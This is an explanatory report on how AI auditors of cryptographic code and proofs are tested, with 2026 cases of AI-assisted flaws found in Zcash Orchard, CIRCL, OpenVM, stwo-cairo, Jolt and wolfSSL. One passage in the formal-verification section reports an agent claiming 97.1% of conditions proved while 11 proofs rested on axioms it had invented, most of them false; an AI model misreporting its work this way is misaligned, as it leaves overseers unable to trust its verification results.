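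## Tests on cryptographic code and proofs with known flaws

When an agent claims it can drain a smart contract, a program can run the attempt on a copy of the blockchain and check the balances. Cryptographic flaws rarely produce a result that is so easy to check, so testers have had to find other ways to decide whether an AI auditor is right. The meaning of the auditor's score depends largely on the method they choose.

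### Why cryptographic errors are hard to score

Fuzzers and similar tools find memory errors because the program crashes. The faulty verifier for composite numbers described earlier doesn't crash when it accepts 1 and 13 as factors of 13. To detect the mistake, a testing program would have to determine that 13 is prime, which is what the verifier is supposed to do.

Some flaws never produce a wrong answer. Suppose a program picks each character of a password from 62 letters and digits by drawing a random number from 0 to 255 and taking the remainder after division by 62. Because 256 = 4 × 62 + 8, eight of the characters come up five times in every 256 draws on average, and the other 54 come up four times. Each password looks fine, and the flaw, called modulo bias, shows only in how often each character appears over many draws. A bias this small does little harm in a password, but a bias in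 the secret random numbers used in some digital signatures can reveal the signing key.

An expert therefore has to judge what the code is for, what its specification requires and which parties are trusted. In SPECA's contest entry, 21 reports failed because they made wrong assumptions about trust. In zkSecurity's early scans of OpenVM, a zkVM, the models' findings were all valid observations about the code, and the models rated several of them Critical or High, but none was exploitable. A grader that checked only whether each report described the code correctly would have passed them all.

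Formal verification comes closest to an automatic test. A developer states a property mathematically, and a program called a proof checker verifies every step of the proof that the code or design has that property. *ShannonProver* (2026) describes a system in which language models write cryptographic proofs for the checker EasyCrypt. The models' errors can waste time but cannot make EasyCrypt accept an invalid proof.

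A formal proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports defects that remained in AI-written security software after formal proof, including a post-quantum encoder that was correct for only one set of parameters. An agent can also add its own assumptions. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026), an agent reported that it had proved 97.1% of the required conditions for a library. A manual audit found 11 "proofs" that rested on axioms the agent had invented, and in 10 of them the claimed property was false for some inputs.

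### Flaws in written security proofs

Cryptographers usually write security proofs in prose and mathematics for other people to read. *Game Hopping in Lean* (2026) explains the usual form. The proof imagines a game between a challenger and an adversary with limited computing power, who wins by breaking the scheme. It then replaces the game, one small step at a time, with others that are easier to analyse, and limits how much each step could change the adversary's chance of success. If the steps change it by at most ε₁, ε₂ and so on, then

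advantage in the real game ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ + advantage in the last game

In the last game, the adversary can succeed only by solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard.

Proofs of this kind often contain subtle gaps. In an invented example, each question the adversary asks adds 2⁻¹²⁸ to its chance of success, and the author counts one question when the adversary may ask 2⁴⁰. The correct limit on that chance is 2⁻⁸⁸, about a trillion times weaker than the proof states. A gap in a proof does not mean that an attack exists, so the scheme might still be secure, and an AI auditor that finds the gap may have no attack to run as evidence.

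Mai and colleagues designed A0, their proof-auditing system, around this problem. Three documents, which they call books, set out how it earns credit. An audit playbook guides the search for flaws, an answerbook lists the reference flaws for each case, and a grading playbook gives the rules for awarding credit. When the books do not cover a case, experts decide it and revise the books, which have version numbers.

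Expert revision can correct an incomplete answer key, which is a weakness of EVMbench and of blind repeat audits, but it also makes scores harder to compare. If experts add a flaw to the answerbook because the auditor reported it, the auditor's recall goes up although the auditor has not improved, so two scores are comparable only under the same version of the answerbook. The quality of the grading rules matters more here than in an ordinary benchmark, because Mai and colleagues intend an AI system to learn from the credit, and a system that learns from a faulty rule will get better at satisfying that rule. The paper's abstract presents the three books as its contribution and gives no recall or false-alarm rate.

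*SnapJudge* (2026) covers a related task, judging proofs in machine-learning papers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rated the problems in 30 proofs on a scale from 0 to 10. Reviewers had pointed out a flaw in 17 of the proofs and described the other 13 as correct. The model rated 12 of the flawed proofs and 2 of the sound ones 5 or higher, a recall of 71% and a false-positive rate of 15%. The prompt instructed the model not to decide whether a proof had a problem, because every published proof leaves some steps and conditions unstated and the answer would always be yes. An AI auditor of cryptographic proofs would face the same difficulty, and without a good measure of severity, it could report a fatal gap among dozens of harmless ones with nothing to distinguish it.

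### Four ways to find logic bugs

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found a way to score logic-bug detection without a judge. The rules that a logic bug breaks, which Anthropic calls invariants, are often implicit. The team tested models on bugs that developers had already fixed, and used each fix to check whether a model had found the bug.

*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the test, in which the model received the code from before the fix and submitted inputs meant to trigger the bug. A bug counted as found if an input gave different results in the old and fixed versions. This method would work for the verifier of composite numbers, since the old version accepts 1 and 13 as factors and a fixed one would reject them. The grader could detect that difference without using any facts about primes. The method cannot confirm a new flaw, because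 no fixed version exists yet.

The test set had 21 bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026. Nine came from the database SQLite, eight from the image library image-png, and four from the compression programs zstd and Brotli. Anthropic tried four methods with Claude Mythos 5:

- In agentic code review, the model reads the source code and looks for flaws.
- With informal correctness proofs, it tries to argue that the code is correct and looks for a bug wherever the argument fails, much as the later version of SPECA does.
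- In fuzzing, the model assists a fuzzer.
- In symbolic execution, the model directs an engine that works out mathematically which inputs would lead to a given result.

Each method had three runs per bug, with up to 1,000 inputs per run, and needed only one success to get credit for a bug. In the blind trials the model had only the code, while in the informed trials it also received the invariant that the bug violated.

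| Method | Bugs found, blind | Bugs found, informed |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 of 21 | 2 of 21 |
| Fuzzing | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |

Anthropic attributes the success of the simpler methods to the models' ability to infer what code is meant to do, form a hypothesis about where it fails and test it. The informed trials of symbolic execution support this explanation. The model spotted 13 of the bugs while reading the source, but the engine confirmed only two of them, so the added symbolic execution step accounted for most of the missed bugs. It is less certain that code review works better than informal proofs, because its lead of three bugs out of 21 could be chance and informal proofs did better in the informed trials.

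The poor result for fuzzing may depend on how Anthropic used it. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes a system called Code-Augur, in which a model first writes the invariants into the program as assertions. These turn a silent logic error into a visible failure that a fuzzer can detect. Feedback then guides the fuzzer closer to violating an assertion. On two other benchmarks, this combination found between 34% and 370% more bugs than leading AI agents did.

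Knowing the invariant nearly doubled the score for code review and more than doubled the score for informal proofs. SPECA showed the same pattern in the Fusaka experiment, where it found every rated flaw once the researchers wrote out the missing properties. Standard algorithms have published specifications, so an auditor of an established library often has the relevant rule available. A new proof system may have no complete specification, and its audit would then be closer to a blind trial.

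Newer models did much better in blind code review. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15, or 71%. Some of the improvement could come from memory, because the bugs were public. Anthropic also questioned the models about the bugs without showing them the code. Memory is less likely to explain the differences among the four methods, which all used the same model.

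None of the 21 bugs was in cryptographic code, so the scores in the table don't directly measure how well agents audit it. The team did examine Caliptra, a root of trust (the component a chip relies on to check its own software), but in a separate search for new flaws. The scoring rule would also be harsher on cryptography, because triggering a soundness bug may require constructing a convincing proof of a false statement, which can take much more work than noticing a missing check. An auditor that could find flaws but not exploit them, like the models that Peng and colleagues tested on recent attacks, would score zero under Anthropic's rule.

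### CryptoScope and grading by similarity

Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *CRYPTOSCOPE*, tested language models on 92 samples of cryptographic code in 11 programming languages. About 57% came from publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in real software, and 30% came from capture-the-flag competitions, whose security puzzles contain weaknesses planted for contestants to find. The researchers wrote the remaining 13%, about 12 samples, as versions of algorithms that violate cryptographic standards. More than two fifths of the samples therefore had deliberate flaws. The paper doesn't report separate scores for the three groups, which might have shown whether the deliberate flaws were easier to find.

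The CryptoScope tool gives a model information it might lack. The model summarises the code. If the code implements one of 42 common algorithms, the model compares it with a reference description; otherwise, the model reasons through a set of security goals. It then retrieves related entries from a knowledge base of more than 12,000 and writes its conclusion. The method runs no code except to test for weak elliptic curves.

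Li and colleagues wrote a reference answer for each sample and compared the models' answers with it in several ways, including cosine similarity and a semantic match rate. Cosine similarity measures how closely two texts point in the same direction once they are converted into vectors, or lists of numbers. For the semantic match rate, a language model judged whether the two texts agreed in meaning.

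| Model | Text similarity, alone | Text similarity, with CryptoScope | Judged match, alone | Judged match, with CryptoScope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70% | 73% | 76% | 83% |
| Qwen-Plus | 67% | 68% | 70% | 71% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61% | 65% | 62% | 68% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 63% | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| GLM-4-Flash | 60% | 65% | 48% | 60% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 61% | 67% | 48% | 49% |

Text similarity was a poor guide to whether an answer was right. Without CryptoScope, GPT-4o-mini's and Claude 3 Haiku's answers were equally similar to the reference answers, but the judge found a match much more often for GPT-4o-mini. With CryptoScope, Claude 3 Haiku's answers became more similar to the reference answers but agreed with them hardly any more often. Two sentences can share almost all their words and mean opposite things, as in the invented examples "the verifier checks that the value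 is in range" and "the verifier never checks that the value is in range".

A language model can usually distinguish those two sentences, but it still compares the report with a reference answer, not the code. If the report describes a different flaw, the comparison can't show whether that flaw is real. The paper's main measure, a credibility score, is further from recall because it combines relevance, informativeness and logical soundness. A well-argued false alarm could score well on all three. Li and colleagues don't report testing the judge against human graders.

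The knowledge base may also have contaminated the test. It contains 298 write-ups of cryptographic puzzles from top competitions, and the test set draws on major competitions too. The paper doesn't describe removing write-ups of the test puzzles, so the tool may have been able to look up some answers. Retrieval accounted for most of the gain in GLM-4-Flash, whose credibility score rose from 54 to 69 with the full tool but only to 56 without the knowledge base. For the stronger DeepSeek-V3, removing the knowledge base eliminated about half of the gain. The weaker model's greater dependence on retrieval could reflect either copied answers or a lack of knowledge.

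### Knowing cryptography, breaking designs and auditing code

AICrypto, a benchmark from 2025, treated knowledge and reasoning as separate skills. According to *CESBench* (2026), which surveys tests of this kind, it combined multiple-choice questions with capture-the-flag challenges and proofs. A multiple-choice question can show that a model knows which values a signature verifier must reject. In a challenge, the model has to notice a weakness, work out what follows from it and use it to recover a secret string that a program can check. Auditing needs both skills, because an auditor that knows a rule may still miss that the code in a long file doesn't enforce it. AICrypto compared its automatic grader for proofs with human experts, while CryptoQA, another benchmark in the survey, compared its judge only with other judges.

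*CryptanalysisBench* (2026) needs no judge. Anthropic released it with ETH Zurich, Tel Aviv University and the University of Haifa, and it has 191 tasks, according to Forkast. Each task gives an agent the source code of one cryptographic algorithm and asks it to win a security game like those used in written proofs. In a standard game for encryption, the adversary submits two messages, the challenger encrypts one at random, and the adversary must say which. Guessing succeeds half the time, so an attack has to do clearly better.

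The challenger generates the keys and answers only the queries that the game allows. It runs in a separate container, so the agent can't read the secrets from memory or disk. The agent submits its attack as a script, which the benchmark reruns in new sessions with new secrets. An attack that nobody anticipated can still win, whereas grading against a reference answer gives no credit for unexpected findings.

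Success in these games differs from success in an audit because each requires finding different mistakes. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) distinguishes errors in how programmers implement an algorithm from mathematical flaws in the algorithm itself. Claude Mythos Preview found flaws of both kinds, including an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. A design flaw is present in every correct implementation, but an auditor normally takes the design as given and looks for places where the code departs from it.

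The rules of the game also exclude things an auditor has to consider. CryptanalysisBench deliberately blocks side channels, which are leaks through something other than the official output, such as the time a calculation takes. That is right for a test of designs, but a library that leaks its key through timing would pass. One success is also enough in the game, as it is for a bug bounty hunter, and a failed attempt does no harm comparable to wasting a developer's time on a false alarm.

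Even an attack that runs may need interpretation. Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used agents to find failures in eight published cryptographic constructions. Each result came with a witness (a concrete set of values that demonstrates the failure) and a control to rule out other explanations. In one commitment scheme, a sealed commitment could be opened to any message. A researcher still had to decide whether each result was a break, a lesser defect or a gap in what the published claims covered. In *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026), separate AI referees examine the mathematics, code and scope of every claimed attack. They see the exact target, the claim and the original evidence, but not the discussion that led to the claim, so that the optimism of the agents who found the attack doesn't influence them.

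In all eight of Naskrecki's cases, the failure was in how the construction used the mathematical problem it relied on. The problem itself could remain hard while the construction leaked information. Finding such errors is closer to auditing than attacking the mathematical problem would be, because it involves comparing what a component guarantees with what the rest of the design requires from it.

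### Clean code and production code

*From FIPS to FPGA with LLM Agents* (2026) measured both missed flaws and false alarms when AI reviewers checked hardware designs for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. In six sessions, the reviewers received a whole design and a plain request to review it, with no particular part named. They found both known flaws in a part the paper calls custody, but often missed those in the verifier. They noticed in three sessions that the verifier lacked checks on a part of its input called the hint, and in only one that it did not check the coefficients of another part, called z.

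The researchers also planted flaws with a script that made random one-line changes, such as deleting a term or reversing a comparison. They kept a change only if the design still passed its functional checks but failed a security check. This comes close to the missing experiment of planting soundness bugs in real cryptographic code, though it used a hardware design instead of a software library. They suggest, but did not test, that results may depend on how far a flaw is from the comment stating the rule it breaks. Three of the four flaws planted in the verifier were next to such a comment, while those in the custody part were 13 to 59 lines away.

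In 3 of 24 sessions on code without known flaws (12.5%), the agent reported a flaw that was not there. With so few sessions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 31%. Li and colleagues describe no samples without flaws, so CryptoScope's scores don't measure how often it would raise a false alarm. Anthropic's 21-bug comparison counted rediscovered bugs and did not penalize failed inputs.

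The tests also cover little production cryptographic code. Anthropic's bugs came from widely used software but not from cryptographic libraries, and CryptoScope's real vulnerabilities were code samples, so an auditor didn't have to find the right place in a large repository. *CESBench* notes that the benchmarks it surveys also leave out cryptography running on physical devices, where an attacker may measure leaks or cause faults. Most evidence about production libraries comes from searches for new flaws, which can't measure recall. For example, zkSecurity's *AI meets Cryptography 1* reports seven flaws in Cloudflare's CIRCL.

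*Mythos and Cybersecurity* cites independent research in which AI systems that found nearly every real bug also reported plausible but nonexistent bugs in code that developers had already fixed. Tests with known flaws could measure these false reports, much as Susan and colleagues did with their paired contracts, because each flaw comes with a fix. Anthropic had the fixed and unfixed code for each of its 21 bugs, but gave the models only the unfixed code.

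## Reports of new flaws found in deployed cryptographic code

In 2026, security firms and researchers reported previously unknown flaws that AI auditors had helped them find in deployed cryptographic code. In most of the cases below, the maintainers confirmed the flaw and released a fix.

### Zcash's Orchard pool

Zcash is a cryptocurrency whose users can hide who is paying whom and how much. They keep hidden coins in shielded pools, and the newest pool, Orchard, opened in May 2022. Every payment from Orchard carries a zero-knowledge proof that the sender may spend the coins and has not spent them before.

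In April 2026, Shielded Labs, an organisation that works on Zcash, hired the security engineer Taylor Hornby to look for flaws in the protocol. On May 29, the day after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, Hornby used the model in a targeted review of the Orchard circuit and found a soundness bug that would have allowed counterfeiting. The bug had been in the circuit since the Orchard pool opened and, according to *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026), had escaped years of scrutiny by many of the world's best cryptographers.

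The circuit multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by a secret number, using a loop that repeatedly doubles and adds. The constraints forced the loop to use the same point at every step, but nothing forced that point to be the one the circuit was meant to multiply. The fix requires the point in the first step to be a copy of the correct one, and the existing constraints then force the remaining steps to use it too. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-ww9q-8r59-xv46* (2026) rates the flaw Critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

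Engineers at the Zcash Open Development Lab (ZODL), which maintains the code, confirmed the flaw within hours, according to *Orchard Vulnerability Successfully Remediated*. Publishing the corrected circuit immediately would have shown attackers where to look, so the network first blocked all Orchard transactions. It switched to the corrected circuit on June 3, about 24 hours later.

Wilcox and colleagues write that an attacker could have created unlimited counterfeit coins within Orchard, whereas the GitHub Advisory Database describes a limit on the damage. Zcash's turnstile mechanism tracks how much currency enters and leaves each pool and blocks withdrawals that exceed the deposits. An attacker therefore could not have increased the total supply, but could have withdrawn counterfeit coins until honest users could not withdraw their own.

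ZODL found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. This is limited reassurance, because the proofs also hide the details that would reveal a counterfeit payment. Wilcox and colleagues think earlier exploitation is unlikely, mainly because few people had the skill and tools to find the flaw. They propose moving all coins from Orchard into a new pool and counting them as they move, so that users do not have to rely on anyone's judgement.

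Hornby contributed a great deal to the discovery. He already knew Zcash well, focused on one circuit, and built a custom scaffold and prompts for the model. The case shows what a specialist can do with a strong model, but nobody has reported whether the model would have found the flaw without him.

An AI-assisted audit of the same code ended on the day Hornby found the flaw. Least Authority's *AI-Assisted Security Auditing in the Zcash Ecosystem* describes seven weeks of work on five Zcash repositories, including those that contain the Orchard circuit and its building blocks. The security firm used Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 to collect possible flaws, and its auditors then confirmed 47 issues, none of them Critical. One high-severity issue was in the repository that contained Hornby's flaw, but it was probably a different issue, since ZODL's emergency response began only after Hornby's report.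 The audit appears to have missed the most serious flaw in its scope.

Least Authority points out that Opus 4.8 came out one day before the firm delivered its reports, too late to use in the audit. Either the newer model or Hornby's narrower focus may explain the different outcomes. The firm divided its time among five repositories and would have liked to concentrate on the most security-critical parts.

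zkSecurity's *Zcash Orchard* (2026) describes a further audit, which began on June 8. Two consultants spent a week on the code and found no other flaw that affected the deployed protocol. They also formally verified a version of the whole circuit in the proof checker Lean. The firm's AI auditor, zkao, flagged two weaknesses in reusable components that could harm other projects but not Orchard.

One of those weaknesses shows how a formal proof can miss a flaw. A hashing component gave no guarantee about its result when the input was empty. The language models that translated the circuit into Lean required the input to be non-empty, so the proof succeeded without revealing the problem. Orchard never hashes an empty input, so the omission was harmless there. But people and AI tools had translated the code without any automatic check that the Lean version matched the original, so the proof might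 describe a slightly different circuit from the one Zcash uses. zkSecurity says it is working on such a check.

### Cloudflare's CIRCL

*AI meets Cryptography* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) describes flaws that zkSecurity's AI tools found in three open-source projects. One project was CIRCL, Cloudflare's experimental library of advanced and post-quantum cryptography. The firm gave language models either a simple prompt or "skills", instructions that its experts maintain. With the skills, Claude Opus 4.6 found five flaws and GPT-5.3 found one. The firm then ran zkao, which found a seventh.

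The models produced only candidate flaws. People at zkSecurity validated each flaw, checked whether an attacker could exploit it, and reported it to Cloudflare, which has fixed all seven. The table compares the AI's severity ratings with Cloudflare's.

| Flaw in CIRCL | AI's rating | Cloudflare's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Shared RSA keys: the code rounded large numbers | Critical | Low |
| Equality proof: the prover could choose the security level | High | Low |
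| Combined signatures: no check that the messages differed | Medium | High |
| Equality proof: the hash ignored minus signs | High | Low |
| Encryption with a pre-shared key: no check that the key was present | Medium | Medium |
| Shared RSA signatures: calculations overflowed or lost fractions | High | Medium |
| Attribute-based encryption: one of two required conditions was enough | Critical | Critical |

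The flaw in the security level is a simple example of a value that the verifier should have fixed in advance. The proof shows that two pairs of numbers share the same secret exponent. As in the proof systems that OtterSec examined, the verifier's challenge comes from a hash. If the challenge has *k* bits, the chance of guessing it is

2⁻ᵏ

Guessing 128 bits is infeasible, but CIRCL read *k* from the proof itself, so the prover could choose how hard guessing would be. The fix removes *k* from the proof and makes the verifying program supply it.

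Another flaw in the same proof came from combining two choices that were each harmless alone. The hash ignored the sign of a number, and the verifier's arithmetic cancelled the sign out in some cases, so a proof of one statement could pass as a proof of another. An auditor that examined the hashing and the arithmetic separately could have approved both. Cloudflare's fix rejects any number outside the permitted range.

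### Why the severity ratings disagree

The AI rated four of the seven CIRCL flaws higher than Cloudflare did, one lower and two the same. A developer who read only the findings that the AI rated High or Critical would have seen five reports, only one of which Cloudflare considered that serious, and would have missed the flaw in combined signatures.

That flaw concerned BLS signatures, which a program can merge into one so that it has less to store and check. In the mode CIRCL used, merging is secure only if all the messages are different. The model found that the code did not check this and named the well-known attack that the check prevents. But it lowered the severity rating because the mode's rules leave the check to the program that calls the library. A person could make the same mistake, since the argument is reasonable if every developer who uses the library knows the rule.

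Cloudflare's ratings are also an imperfect standard, because they come from its bounty programme, which considers whether a flaw affects the company's live services. The flaw in the security level removed all assurance from the proof but received a Low rating. Another company that relied on the same proof for payments could reasonably rate it Critical. Some of the AI's apparent overrating may therefore come from judging how bad a flaw could be for any user of the library, instead of how bad it was for Cloudflare.

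zkSecurity suspects that the models struggle because they cannot see how other programs use a library. Its workaround is to let developers describe their threat model and severity preferences in a configuration file. The firm still relies on people to set the final rating.

### OpenVM and bron-crypto

OpenVM was harder for the plain models, which found nothing exploitable even when the firm tried again with newer versions. zkSecurity's *AI meets Cryptography 2* suggests a reason. In a library such as CIRCL, each agent can audit one folder because the folder usually contains a single algorithm. The parts of a zkVM depend on each other much more, and two parts that are secure separately may be insecure together.

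After running for more than nine and a half hours, zkao found a critical soundness bug in an OpenVM library for pairings. These are calculations on elliptic curves that many SNARK verifiers and signature schemes depend on. A full pairing check takes a number *f*, raises it to an enormous power and tests whether the result is 1. To save time, OpenVM asks the prover for two extra numbers, *c* and *u*, and checks a cheaper equation:

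*f* × *u* = *c*^λ

Here λ is a fixed exponent. The shortcut is safe only if *u* belongs to a particular smaller set of numbers, and OpenVM never checked that it did. The program stores *u* as six coefficients, so the missing check is whether three of them are zero.

OpenVM's maintainers gave the flaw the same Critical rating as zkao had and fixed it in version 1.6.0. The flaw was in a library for programs that run on the zkVM, not in the system that proves that those programs ran correctly, so it affected only programs that used the library. These could include bridges and blockchains that verify other proofs. zkSecurity decided after a quick manual check that the finding was worth reporting, and its staff then validated it fully. They did not have time to examine zkao's many other findings in depth.

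The third project, bron-crypto, is Bron Labs's library for threshold signatures, which let several parties sign together without any one of them holding the whole key. Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex 5.3 took turns as auditor and validator and produced 30 findings. zkSecurity describes only four, because the developers had fixed the rest before the firm could validate them. The published evidence therefore establishes only those four as real flaws.

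The most serious of the four was a mix-up in how the library generated keys. Each party splits its share of the key into two pieces, *x*′ and *x*″, and the other parties should combine encrypted versions of them as

3*x*′ + *x*″

The code calculated *x*′ + 3*x*″ instead. The mistake could prevent the parties from signing, which would leave a wallet's funds impossible to move, but it did not reveal the key. The AI rated the flaw Critical and Bron Labs rated it High.

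The other three flaws were a function that gave the opposite answer when checking whether a point lies on a curve, a hash function that discarded earlier input, and a test for zero that tested for one instead. The first two of these were in adapters that Bron Labs's own protocols did not use, so they mostly endangered outside developers. Bron Labs rated them Medium and Low, while the AI rated both High. Both rated the faulty zero test Low, and Bron Labs fixed all four flaws.

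The AI rated seven of the 12 flaws in the series higher than the maintainer did, four the same and one lower. People had already selected these findings as worth publishing, so the AI's ratings of the discarded candidates could be much further off.

zkSecurity calls the bron-crypto flaws "typo" bugs that popular coding agents can now detect. It also observes that repeated runs with the same model and a similar prompt tend to produce the same findings. After a few runs, the firm argues, improving the scaffold helps more than running the model again. It gives no figures for this, and says that it is studying how many runs are needed.

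### stwo-cairo and Jolt

The company Axiom built an AI auditor to look for soundness bugs in OpenVM, then tried it on stwo-cairo, StarkWare's proof system for Starknet, a blockchain that held about $400 million of users' assets. Sun (2026) reports in *Finding a vulnerability in Starknet’s zero-knowledge proof system with our AI auditor* that the auditor found a soundness bug from a general prompt that didn't direct it to a particular component. The auditor confirmed the bug by producing a false proof that the unmodified verifiers accepted.

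The verifier adds up values from different parts of the proof and requires the total to be zero. One of those values was missing from the hash that produces the verifier's challenges, so the prover could choose it after seeing them. OtterSec found the same type of omission in six proof systems. StarkWare paid a bounty and fixed the flaw soon after Axiom reported it on June 5. Only an authorised prover can submit proofs to Starknet, so an outsider would have had to compromise that prover to use the flaw.

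People took little direct part in the search, but Axiom had given the agents a database of real flaws from its reviews of OpenVM, together with false alarms that the auditor had raised before. Sun does not say which language models the system uses or how many other candidate flaws it produced.

The first version of Sun's article claimed that the flaw had existed since StarkWare published the code and that an audit by zkSecurity had missed it. zkSecurity objected, and Axiom found that the audited version had contained the necessary checks. A developer had removed them while reorganising the code in June 2026. The case is therefore an example of AI catching a new mistake within days, when no human audit was due, rather than finding a flaw that expert auditors had overlooked.

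*Two bugs in Jolt* (Jo, 2026) reports one soundness bug and one completeness bug in Jolt, the zkVM developed by a16z crypto. The soundness bug involved private input, which the verifier knows only through a commitment. The verifier normally checks in several stages that the program used the committed input. When one of the stages was unnecessary, the verifier skipped it without connecting the stages on either side, so it never checked that the program had used the committed input. The fix restores the connection between those stages.

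The completeness bug affected an instruction that calculates the remainder of a division. RISC-V, the instruction set that Jolt follows, defines the remainder after division by zero as the number being divided. For one extreme negative number, Jolt calculated this remainder correctly but could not prove it, because it allowed one bit too few for an intermediate value. The developers had already corrected the same limit in a related division instruction.

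Both discoveries started from a recent fix. For the remainder instruction, QED, the company behind the report, asked whether similar instructions still had the old limit. A related correction had drawn attention to the part of the verifier that contained the soundness bug. Starting from fixes gives an auditor much less code to search, but it favours flaws that resemble ones already found.

The Jolt team fixed both bugs. Jo calls the soundness bug critical but does not give the team's rating, name a model or explain what people contributed. O'Grady (2026), in *QED x Commonware*, describes QED as an AI system that finds flaws and writes exploits autonomously. QED came from the team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition for automated security systems. O'Grady's description doesn't establish how the Jolt search worked.

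### Comparing implementations with Chai

Most of these searches examined one project at a time. Villa, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Chai*, instead sent the same input to many programs that implement the same standard and looked for differences in how they handled it. They tested 47 libraries that check the certificates websites use to prove their identity (X.509), login tokens (JWT) or the messages behind single sign-on (SAML).

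An AI agent proposes a change to a valid certificate or message, and an ordinary program builds the altered version and sends it to every library in the group. The agent uses the results to choose its next change. Other AI components then sort the disagreements between libraries, and people review the resulting reports. A disagreement is most informative when a few libraries accept something that nearly all the others reject, because those few are probably wrong.

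Chai used 1,500 certificates to find 147 different patterns of disagreement. The best conventional tool used about 500,000 and found 73, including 43 that Chai had missed, so the two approaches still complement each other.

The two most serious flaws Chai found were in wolfSSL, a library used in billions of devices. To check a website's certificate, a program follows a chain of certificates back to an issuer it already trusts. While checking a chain, wolfSSL temporarily treated the certificates in the middle as trusted issuers. If the chain was invalid, wolfSSL should have removed them all, but it identified them by an optional label, so a certificate without the label stayed on the trusted list. The maintainers reproduced this flaw in about 90 minutes and fixed it in version 5.9.2. The other flaw was in how wolfSSL handled the depth of a chain.

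Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had recently helped audit wolfSSL but had not reported either flaw. Villa and colleagues also tested whether ordinary coding agents could find the flaws by reading the source code. They ran Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex 30 times each. Each agent had ten runs without a hint, ten with the name of the affected file and ten with a hint about a particular code change. Codex never found either flaw. Claude Code usually found the depth flaw when it had no hint (the paper gives the count as both seven and ten out of ten), but it found the label flaw only once in its 30 runs.

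zkSecurity's observation that repeated runs find the same flaws may hold for easy flaws, but a team that stopped after three or four runs would probably have missed the label flaw. If each run has a 1-in-30 chance of finding a flaw, a team needs about 20 runs for an even chance of finding it. The estimate is rough because it depends on a single success.

Chai also traces some disagreements to the applications that use a library. In 2018, for example, the node-jose library accepted login tokens that carried their own verification key. The standard permits such keys, and the library left applications to decide which keys to trust, but some applications treated a successful check as proof that a token was genuine. The maintainers made the feature optional. When Chai finds this kind of ambiguity, it looks up which applications depend on the library and has an agent check each one for that mistake.

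Villa and colleagues report "over 100" vulnerabilities. Most are in applications, and the researchers were still investigating these when they published the paper. Fewer than 20 are in libraries. The researchers confirmed those, and maintainers have acknowledged the ones in certificate libraries. Chai's total is therefore not comparable with zkSecurity's smaller number of validated and fixed flaws.

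The method needs at least two programs that should behave identically, so it suits established standards better than new proof systems. It could not have found the flaw in the Orchard circuit unless somebody had written an independent version of the circuit for comparison. Unlike SPECA, it would also miss a mistake that every library shares.

### What the cases leave unmeasured

One confirmed flaw is enough to show that AI auditors can find flaws of that kind. The cases from Orchard, CIRCL, OpenVM, stwo-cairo and Jolt show this for soundness bugs caused by a missing check. The maintainers' fixes are good evidence that these flaws were real, even if the discoverers had an interest in publicising them.

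Recall cannot be calculated from the same reports. zkSecurity's *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* acknowledges that its AI auditors missed some flaws that the firm found later, but doesn't say how many. The firm calls this irrelevant to attackers and defenders. That is right for attackers, but a defender deciding whether to deploy a library needs to know how much an audit has probably missed, and the wolfSSL and Orchard cases suggest that an audit can miss flaws of the highest severity.

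Precision is unknown too. zkSecurity scanned more than 200 cryptographic projects and collected over a thousand candidates, most of which it had not yet checked. Its 12 published flaws are about 1% of that total, but this is not a measure of precision because unchecked candidates may also be real. The firm also concentrated on popular and well-maintained projects, so the candidates it did check are not a random sample. Least Authority's auditors rejected a significant number of false alarms and duplicates, but the firm does not say how many.

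Published costs cover only part of the work. Villa and colleagues put the cost of finding the two wolfSSL flaws at $1.07 and $2.05. Those figures exclude the staff time spent writing about 20,000 lines of code for the certificate tests and the two to five hours needed to prepare each disclosure. Hornby found the Orchard flaw in one day with Opus 4.8, but he had been searching since April and had years of experience with Zcash. A cost per flaw would have to include that preparation and all unsuccessful searches.

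Teams are least likely to publish their unsuccessful searches. zkSecurity and Least Authority sell security audits, QED's business is automated flaw-finding, and Axiom uses its auditor to promote the security of its own software. Villa and colleagues are university researchers, but they too have reason to emphasise successes. To its credit, zkSecurity described its failed scans of OpenVM, although in an article about its own product's success. As more teams run these tools, the number of published flaws will probably rise even if the share of successful searches stays the same.

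## False alarms, missed flaws and the cost of telling them apart

An AI auditor can find more flaws by reporting weaker suspicions, but more of its reports will then be false alarms. Somebody has to read every report to pick out the real flaws.

### The arithmetic of rare flaws

Most functions in a program are sound, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. Take a program with 500 functions, 5 of them flawed. An auditor with a recall of 80% finds 4 of the 5. If it also flags 5% of the 495 sound functions, it raises about 25 false alarms, and only 4 of its 29 reports (14%) are real. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it raises about 5, and 4 of its 9 reports (44%) are real. In general,

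precision = (recall × flawed functions) / (recall × flawed functions + false-alarm rate × sound functions)

Better recall hardly improves precision here. An auditor that found all 5 flaws but still flagged 5% of the sound functions would have a precision of 17%.

Precision also falls as the code improves. If only 1 of the 500 functions were flawed, about one in 32 reports from the auditor with 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate would be correct. An auditor's precision on a test set full of flaws is therefore a poor guide to its precision on a library that has been through several audits, which is why CTFBench's overreporting index counts false alarms per line of sound code instead.

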